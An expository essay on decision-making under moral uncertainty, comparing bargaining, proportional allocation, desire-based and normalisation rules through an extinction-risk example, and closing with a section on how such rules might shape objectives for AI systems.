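Some philosophers would replace EMV with a rule under which high stakes have less influence. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt (2019), in *A bargaining-theoretic approach to moral uncertainty*, imagine a representative for each theory and ask what the representatives would agree to. They use a solution from the economist John Nash, which selects the option that maximises

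(u₁ − d₁)^c₁ × (u₂ − d₂)^c₂

where c₁ is the credence in the first theory, u₁ the value of the option on that theory, and d₁ the value on that theory of what happens if the representatives fail to agree. Multiplying one theory's values by a million multiplies the score of every option by the same factor, so the ranking does not change. The rule therefore needs no exchange rate between theories.

Consider the extinction choice again, with credence 0.01 in the total view and 0.99 in the person-affecting view. Suppose that the representatives can agree to a lottery that selects the safe option with probability q, and that each gets their worst option if they fail to agree. In millions of lives, they then maximise

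(693q)^0.01 × (7(1 − q))^0.99

The maximum is at q = 0.01, so the person should take the safe option with 1 percent probability. The answer would be the same if the total view's gain were 693 trillion lives. This prevents fanaticism, but it also means that the stakes make no difference in a simple choice between two options.

The result depends on what would happen if the representatives failed to agree, and because the negotiation is imaginary, no fact settles that. Suppose failure would leave present people worse off than the safe option would by more than 693 million lives' worth of well-being, about a tenth of their total. If nothing else changes, the rule then selects the safe option outright, even at 1 percent credence. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt therefore describe bargaining as more resistant to fanaticism than expected value, but not immune to it.

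Greaves and Cotton-Barratt are more troubled by the "problem of small worlds". In their example, Jenny must decide whether to kill one person or let two die, and whether to give a million dollars to homeless people or to reducing extinction risk. She divides her credence equally between total utilitarianism, on which the donation matters far more, and a common-sense theory, on which the decision about killing matters far more. If she treats these as separate choices, then under bargaining she should toss a coin for each. If she treats them as one choice, the theories' representatives can trade, and she should let the two die and give the money to reducing extinction risk. There seems to be no principled way to decide how much to include in a single choice. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt tentatively conclude that bargaining is inferior to at least one version of expected value, although their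 published paper is more even-handed.

### Dividing resources by credence

Michael Plant is more favourable to bargaining in an essay for the Happier Lives Institute, a research organisation. In one of Plant's cases, a donor has credence 0.6 in a total utilitarian theory on which reducing extinction risk is hundreds of times more cost-effective than reducing poverty, and 0.4 in a person-affecting view that favours reducing poverty. To maximise expected value, the donor would have to spend everything on extinction risk, even if their credence in the total view were only 1 percent. Plant instead gives each theory a share of the money equal to the donor's credence in it. Extinction risk then gets 60 percent and poverty 40 percent, unless the theories' representatives can find a better deal.

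Kaczmarek, Lloyd and Plant (2025), in *Moral Uncertainty, Proportionality and Bargaining*, develop this into a theory they call the moral marketplace. Each representative starts with a proportional share of the person's resources and can trade with the others. Trade prevents waste. Suppose that Jane is torn equally between total utilitarianism and anti-natalism, on which creating people is wrong. If one half of her money pays for fertility treatment and the other for contraception, the two halves cancel out. Both theories also see some value in malaria nets. Let f, c and m be the shares that go to fertility treatment, contraception and nets. In the paper's example, the representatives maximise

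(10f − 10c + 3m) × (−10f + 10c + 3m)

which is the same as 9m² − 100(f − c)². The best choice is to spend everything on nets.

In the extinction case, a person with 1 percent credence in the total view would make a hundredth of the proposed sacrifice. If the benefits shrink in proportion, present people give up 0.001 percent of their well-being and lower the risk of extinction by 1 in 10 million. On the total view, this achieves only a hundredth of the available good. The division would also stay the same if the future were a thousand times larger, unless that made a new trade possible.

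When a choice cannot be divided, Kaczmarek and colleagues suggest either holding a lottery weighted by credence or choosing the option most likely to win such a lottery. In one case, the lottery gives a 10 percent chance of pushing a man in front of a trolley, which one of them finds plausible and another finds wildly unattractive. Choosing the option most likely to win avoids that result, but when two theories conflict and no bargain between them is possible, it amounts to following the favourite theory. Someone with 1 percent credence in the total view would therefore not make an all-or-nothing sacrifice for it.

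The proposed answer to the problem of small worlds is to treat everything a person can decide at a given moment as one choice. Jenny can decide about the killing and the donation together, so she should. This is sensible in her case, but it makes the right choice depend on how much a person can plan at once.

### Using desires in place of a theory's values

Makins (2025), in *Suppositional Desires and Rational Choice Under Moral Uncertainty*, keeps the expected-value formula but replaces the value a theory assigns to an option with the strength of the person's desire for that option on the supposition that the theory is true. These desires can reflect self-interest as well as morality, and on Makins's view of rationality, they need not match the values the theory assigns.

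Suppose someone would prefer the safe option if the total view were true and the risky one if the person-affecting view were true, and that the first preference would be 20 times as strong as the second. The ratio of 99 from the 2017 estimate then no longer affects the choice. They should choose the safe option only if their credence in the total view is above 1/21, or about 4.8 percent. At 1 percent, they should take the risk.

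This approach also covers theories that the 2017 argument leaves out. A person can imagine that a theory with gaps or cycles is true and still have definite desires about the options. Makins also needs no exchange rate between theories, since all the desires belong to one person.

The obvious objection is that this proposal is too permissive, because people can avoid a demanding theory by caring less about what it demands. Makins replies that such people may deserve moral criticism without being irrational. Makins accepts that the fanaticism problem returns if moral judgements necessarily provide overriding motivation, a view Makins calls strong motivational internalism, but thinks that anyone who holds this view has little reason to object when a high-stakes theory decides a choice. The larger limitation is that the proposal offers little to the people to whom the 2017 argument matters most.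 Someone who wants to do what is morally best, and whose desires match each theory's values, gets the same answer as before.

### Is one percent a fanatical credence?

A credence of 1 percent in the total view is a thousand times higher than the credence in Baker's example. Greaves and Ord also note that a sizeable minority of specialists accept the total view, and that it is a natural extension of a plausible way of comparing populations of the same size. It would be odd to treat the total view like the mugger's promise. The settlement estimate doesn't change this, because the argument applies to people whose credence in the total view is far above the tiny minimum the argument requires.

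The extinction case, however, also involves an empirical gamble, at odds of 1 in 100,000. With 1 percent credence in the total view, the chance that the view is true and that the sacrifice prevents extinction is about 1 in 10 million. That is much closer to the probabilities in Pascal's Mugging than 1 percent is. But most of this improbability is empirical, and even someone certain of the total view would face odds of 1 in 100,000. If making the sacrifice at those odds is fanatical, the problem is with using expected value to decide under empirical risk. This supports MacAskill and colleagues' claim that the two problems should have the same solution, at least for this choice.

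It is less clear that the recommendations are mild. Giving up 0.1 percent of one's well-being is a small sacrifice, but the argument can be repeated. On the 2017 figures, someone with 2 percent credence in the total view should keep making sacrifices of that size until another would reduce the risk of extinction by only half as much as the first did.

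## How the choice of scale affects long-run priorities and AI objectives

The 1 percent threshold in the extinction case depends on content-based comparison. Structural comparison, which uses only the spread of each theory's values, can give the total view far less influence.

### Giving every theory an equal say

Range normalisation rescales each theory so that the gap between the best and worst options is the same for all of them. Variance normalisation instead equalises the variance, which measures how far values lie from their average. Greaves and Ord explain that a main motive for both methods is to give two theories equal influence when a person has equal credence in them.

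In the extinction case, 693 million lives' worth of well-being is at stake on the total view and 7 million on the person-affecting view. If the safe and risky options are the only ones, either method rescales these stakes to be equal, so the safe option ranks higher only if the person's credence in the total view is above 50 percent.

The result changes if we add a third option that nobody would choose, one that benefits no one and guarantees that no later generation exists. On the total view this option loses 7 × 10¹³ lives, so the gap between the original two options is now about 1/100,000 of the range. On the person-affecting view the range is still 7 million. Range normalisation therefore favours the safe option only if credence in the total view is at least about 99.999 percent. It is hard to see why an option that everyone will reject should make that difference.

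Normalising over a wide, fixed set of outcomes avoids this problem, but someone has to choose the set and decide how much weight each outcome gets. Suppose that, on the content-based scale, the total view's values have a standard deviation (the square root of the variance) k times as large as the person-affecting view's. After variance normalisation, the total view prevails in the extinction case when

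credence in the total view / credence in the person-affecting view > k/99.

The threshold is about 1 percent if k is 1, as before, 50 percent if k is 99, and about 99 percent if k is 10,000. k is large when the set contains many enormous populations and small when it consists of everyday choices. This is why Greaves and Ord say that under structural comparison "all bets are off". The total view can still overpower its rivals, but only on some versions of the method.

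Baker objects that normalisation erases real differences in stakes. Someone might have equal credence in Peter Singer's view and in Dudeism. Singer argued in a 1972 essay on famine that people should make great sacrifices to help those in need. Dudeism is a self-styled religion, inspired by the film *The Big Lebowski*, that teaches people to take it easy. Normalisation gives both outlooks the same influence over how this person spends their time and money. Baker thinks they should spend much more of both on helping others than on leisure such as bowling, because a great deal is at stake if Singer is right and very little if Dudeism is.

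Baker notes that the method's leading advocates propose it for theories that have no common scale. That may excuse using the method in the Dudeism case, if we have no other way to compare the stakes. But the total view and person-affecting views do have a plausible common scale, and normalising them discards it.

MacAskill (2019), in *Practical Ethics Given Moral Uncertainty*, warns that philosophers have drawn practical lessons from moral uncertainty "too simplistically". One reason is that moral issues interact. If a vegetarian diet costs an extra $1.53 a week, someone who adopts it in case eating meat is wrong will spend about $3,200 over 40 years, which was roughly the cost of saving a life in a poor country when he wrote. The other reason is that people can reasonably adopt different exchange rates between theories. If someone divides their credence among several rates, the rate with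 the highest stakes will tend to determine what they should do. MacAskill finds this plausible up to a point, but worries that it becomes fanatical when the credence in that rate is very small.

### Bounded and unbounded views

MacAskill (2025), in *Better Futures*, a series of essays on improving the long-term future, returned to the question of scale. One of the essays, "No Easy Eutopia", written with Fin Moorhouse, considers someone with equal credence in three utilitarian views. Value has no limit on the first, an upper and a lower limit on the second, and only an upper limit on the third. The essay first sets extinction at 0 and the best feasible future at 1 on every view:

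| View | Worst feasible future | Extinction | Common-sense utopia | Best feasible future |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No limit | −1 | 0 | 0.0001 | 1 |
| Upper and lower limit | −1 | 0 | 0.8 | 1 |
| Upper limit only | −10,000 | 0 | 0.8 | 1 |

A common-sense utopia is a society like ours without its most glaring flaws and with plenty of what people now want. On the two bounded views, its value is close to that of the best feasible future, while on the unbounded view it has almost none of the achievable value. Its average value across the three views is (0.0001 + 0.8 + 0.8)/3, or about 0.533. A guaranteed common-sense utopia is therefore as good as a 53 percent chance of the best feasible future with extinction otherwise.

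Moorhouse and MacAskill reject this scale because it depends on how big the universe is. Around the 1920s, astronomers began to realise that the part of the universe humanity could affect was over a billion times larger than they had thought. On the unbounded view, that discovery makes the best feasible future vastly better. If the scale keeps that future's value fixed at 1, the value of everything else on that view has to shrink, and a choice with the same known effects as before gets less than a billionth of its former weight. It would be absurd for the unbounded view to lose nearly all its influence because there turned out to be more to gain.

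They think variance normalisation over a fixed distribution of outcomes is more plausible. It gives the three views equal stakes overall, but the gap in value between extinction and the best feasible future is larger on the unbounded view than on the other two.

The views can also be compared in pairs. The unbounded view and the view with only an upper limit seem to agree about how bad suffering is, so the worst feasible future should have the same value on both. The two bounded views seem to agree about good futures, so their values for good futures should match. With the table's figures, this multiplies the unbounded view's values by 10,000 and leaves the others unchanged.

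The essay then compares a safety-focused option with an upside-focused one. The safety-focused option offers a 90 percent chance of common-sense utopia, a 5 percent chance of the best feasible future and a 5 percent chance of extinction. The upside-focused option offers a 70 percent chance of the best feasible future, a 20 percent chance of extinction and a 10 percent chance of the worst feasible future. On the original scale, the safety-focused option scores about 0.53 and the upside-focused option about −333, far worse than extinction. Applying the pairwise scale to the table gives the safety-focused option about 167 and the upside-focused option about 1,667. Under variance normalisation, the essay finds the two options nearly equal, with the safety-focused option slightly ahead.

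Moorhouse and MacAskill cautiously conclude that unbounded views should have more influence than bounded ones when all the options are better than extinction. This gives the 2017 argument some support, although they start with a credence of one third in the unbounded view, not 1 percent. They also acknowledge that someone could resist the conclusion by setting the scale before knowing what the universe is like. The unbounded view might then have most of its influence in universes where far more value is possible than in ours, and very little here.

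### Views that behave like the total view

Some bounded views are closer to the total view in practice than they seem. If the limit applies to the value of the whole universe, and the universe contains a vast number of other civilisations, humanity can change the total only slightly. Over such a small range, a smooth value curve is almost a straight line, so each extra life adds nearly as much value as the last.

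The average view behaves similarly. If n people with average well-being w join a background population of Z people with average well-being b, the overall average changes by

n(w − b)/(n + Z).

When Z is much larger than n, each new life changes the average by about (w − b)/Z, so b acts as a critical level.

The 2024 version of *Non-Additive Axiologies in Large Worlds* applies this to extinction risk, assuming 10¹⁰ present people at well-being level 1, 10¹⁷ possible future people at level 2, and an even chance of catastrophe. With no background population, the average view supports giving up about 0.002 percent of present well-being to lower the risk by 1 in 100,000. Adding a background population of 10¹³ with an average well-being of zero raises the acceptable sacrifice to about 4 percent. The 10¹³ figure is a cautious estimate for past mammals that gives small, short-lived animals less weight.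 With a background of 10²⁰, a low estimate for all the vertebrates that have ever lived, the same reduction in risk would be worth more than all present well-being.

A defender of the average view could count only those whom our actions might still affect. According to the paper, this gives up the idea of making the world as a whole better. This restriction also leaves a large background population, because most choices hardly change the welfare of the trillion or more wild mammals that will live over the next century.

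The average view still adds little to the case for survival under EMV. With a background population of 10²⁰, adding the whole future population raises the average by only about 0.002, while the gain on the total view is 2 × 10¹⁷. A higher exchange rate could give the average view real influence, but the effect would depend on b. If most of the background consists of small animals whose welfare is near zero, the average view would support the total view. If it consists of flourishing alien civilisations, the average view could oppose adding human lives that are merely good.

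### Predicting long-run effects

All these comparisons assume that people can tell which actions will improve the distant future. In *The scope of longtermism*, Thorstad doubts that long-run effects are often large and predictable enough to far outweigh short-run ones.

Large effects seldom last. Half a century after American bombing in Japan and Vietnam, researchers found no significant differences in population, poverty or consumption between the areas hit hardest and those hit least. Hiroshima and Nagasaki had regained their pre-war populations by the mid-1950s. Good and bad possibilities also tend to cancel out when there is little evidence. Rome's destruction of Carthage changed history, but it is still very hard to say whether for better or worse. Finally, people can choose only among the options they are aware of, which may leave out some unexamined plan with enormous long-run benefits.

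The 2017 extinction estimate is sensitive to this kind of doubt. Suppose the sacrifice has a 51 percent chance of lowering the risk of extinction by 1 in 100,000 and a 49 percent chance of raising it by the same amount. The expected gain falls from 700 million lives to 14 million. After subtracting the loss of 7 million, the sacrifice is better by 7 million on the total view and worse by 7 million on the person-affecting view. The threshold therefore rises from 1 percent to 50 percent.

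Thorstad allows for exceptions, such as asteroid tracking. Since the 1990s, the Space Guard Survey has mapped about 95 percent of the near-Earth asteroids more than a kilometre across, at a cost of $70 million. Thorstad estimates that this comes to about $7 per expected future life if 10¹³ people are still to come. But the cost is about $42,000 under the stated assumptions that such an impact happens once every 6,000 centuries and that an undetected one has a one-in-a-million chance of causing extinction. That is more than the several thousand dollars it takes to save a life today, though a future population a hundred times larger would lower it to $420. Asteroid tracking is still a plausible exception, but a less clear one than it would be at $7 per life.

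### Survival, settlement or quality

Even if the total view prevails, preventing extinction may not be the top priority. In *Better Futures*, MacAskill compares raising the chance that humanity survives with raising the value of the future if it does. Suppose the chance of surviving this century is 80 percent, and a surviving civilisation can expect to achieve 10 percent of the value of the best feasible future. Removing all risk would gain 0.2 × 0.1, or 2 percent of that value. Making every surviving future as good as possible would gain 0.8 × 0.9, or 72 percent, which is 36 times as much.

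These figures compare the sizes of the two problems but don't measure how much anyone can do about either. MacAskill thinks improving the future is probably harder than protecting it, so he concludes only that the two have roughly similar priority. Thorstad's doubts apply especially to improving the future, because it is harder to tell whether a policy will improve a civilisation thousands of years from now than whether it makes an asteroid strike less likely.

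Moral uncertainty gives a further reason to care about quality. For a future population of fixed size, raising everyone's well-being makes the outcome better according to the total view, the average view and every critical-level view, but preventing extinction can make it worse according to the average and critical-level views if future lives fall below the relevant level. A positive critical level also makes quality matter relatively more. If future lives are at 10, raising them to 13 increases the value of the future by 30 percent on the total view. With an averaged critical level of 4, the value per life rises from 6 to 9, or 50 percent. In the earlier book *What We Owe the Future* (2022), MacAskill also drew on moral uncertainty to support a low but positive critical level.

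Of the three priorities, settling space is the most sensitive to the averaged level. The 2017 estimate assumed that settlers would have half the quality of life of people on Earth. If life on Earth is at 10, each settler's life adds 5 on the total view but only 1 with an averaged level of 4, and an averaged level above 5 makes settlement a net loss. If the level is that uncertain, ensuring that settlements would be good places to live should come before founding as many as possible.

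### Objectives for AI systems

The 2017 result, with its conditions, would apply to an AI system that ranked outcomes by EMV. The system's designers would have to supply both the credences and the exchange rate. In the extinction case, the exchange rate can move the threshold from 1 percent to 50 percent or more, though it could easily be mistaken for a technical detail.

In *Impossibility and Uncertainty Theorems in AI Value Alignment* (2019), Peter Eckersley drew on the impossibility theorems of population ethics to argue that AI systems making high-stakes decisions about human lives should not have a strict objective function, because any such function would violate strong moral intuitions. He suggested uncertain objectives instead, such as a ranking with gaps or a probability distribution over complete rankings. If the ranking has gaps, the system needs another way to choose between options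 it cannot compare, such as asking a person. A probability distribution requires a rule for combining the rankings, and if designers attach sizes to the differences in value and take the expected value, the total view can again dominate.

Adrien Ecoffet and Joel Lehman tested voting between moral theories in *Reinforcement Learning Under Moral Uncertainty* (2021). They trained simple agents on versions of the trolley problem, in which an agent can save several people by harming one. One voting system gave each theory a limited number of votes to influence the agent's actions. This stopped a theory from gaining influence merely because it assigned larger values to outcomes, but it could ignore real differences in stakes and miss compromises acceptable on every theory. They also tested a system that uses variance normalisation, which handles compromises better but is open to Baker's objection.

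In *Moral Uncertainty and the Problem of Fanaticism* (2023), Jazon Szabo and colleagues defined fanaticism mathematically and proposed two rules that avoid it. One selects the option with the highest median value across theories, weighted by credence. The other drops the most extreme values before averaging. In the extinction case, the median rule favours the risky option whenever credence in the person-affecting view is above 50 percent, however large the future might be.

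The trimmed average lets a view's high stakes affect the decision only if credence in that view exceeds a cutoff. Suppose the rule drops the top and bottom 5 percent of credence, and we measure the safe option's value relative to the risky one. At 5 percent credence, the total view has no influence. At 6 percent, 1 percentage point survives the trimming and contributes 693 million in favor of the safe option. The other 89 points contribute 7 million each against it, or 623 million in total, so the safe option wins. Designers who choose this rule still need a common scale and must also defend the cutoff.

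A developer can also give a model general guidance instead of a formula. In the constitution it published for its Claude models in January 2026, Anthropic asks them to stay uncertain across ethical views and not adopt a single fixed framework. It also asks them to treat a conclusion that seriously conflicts with widely shared values as a strong sign that their reasoning has gone wrong. This guidance would probably stop a model from acting on the Effective Repugnant Conclusion. It helps much less with a choice like the 0.1 percent sacrifice, where neither option conflicts with values that most people share.

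In his 2025 essays, MacAskill argues against committing now to any particular vision of the future, because people have almost no idea what the best feasible futures would look like. He would rather aim for a society that keeps many futures open and makes major decisions through careful reflection. He also wants advanced AI to have good, reflective values and to accept correction. An AI system with permanently fixed credences and exchange rates would suit that aim poorly, since new arguments in population ethics could give reason to change both.
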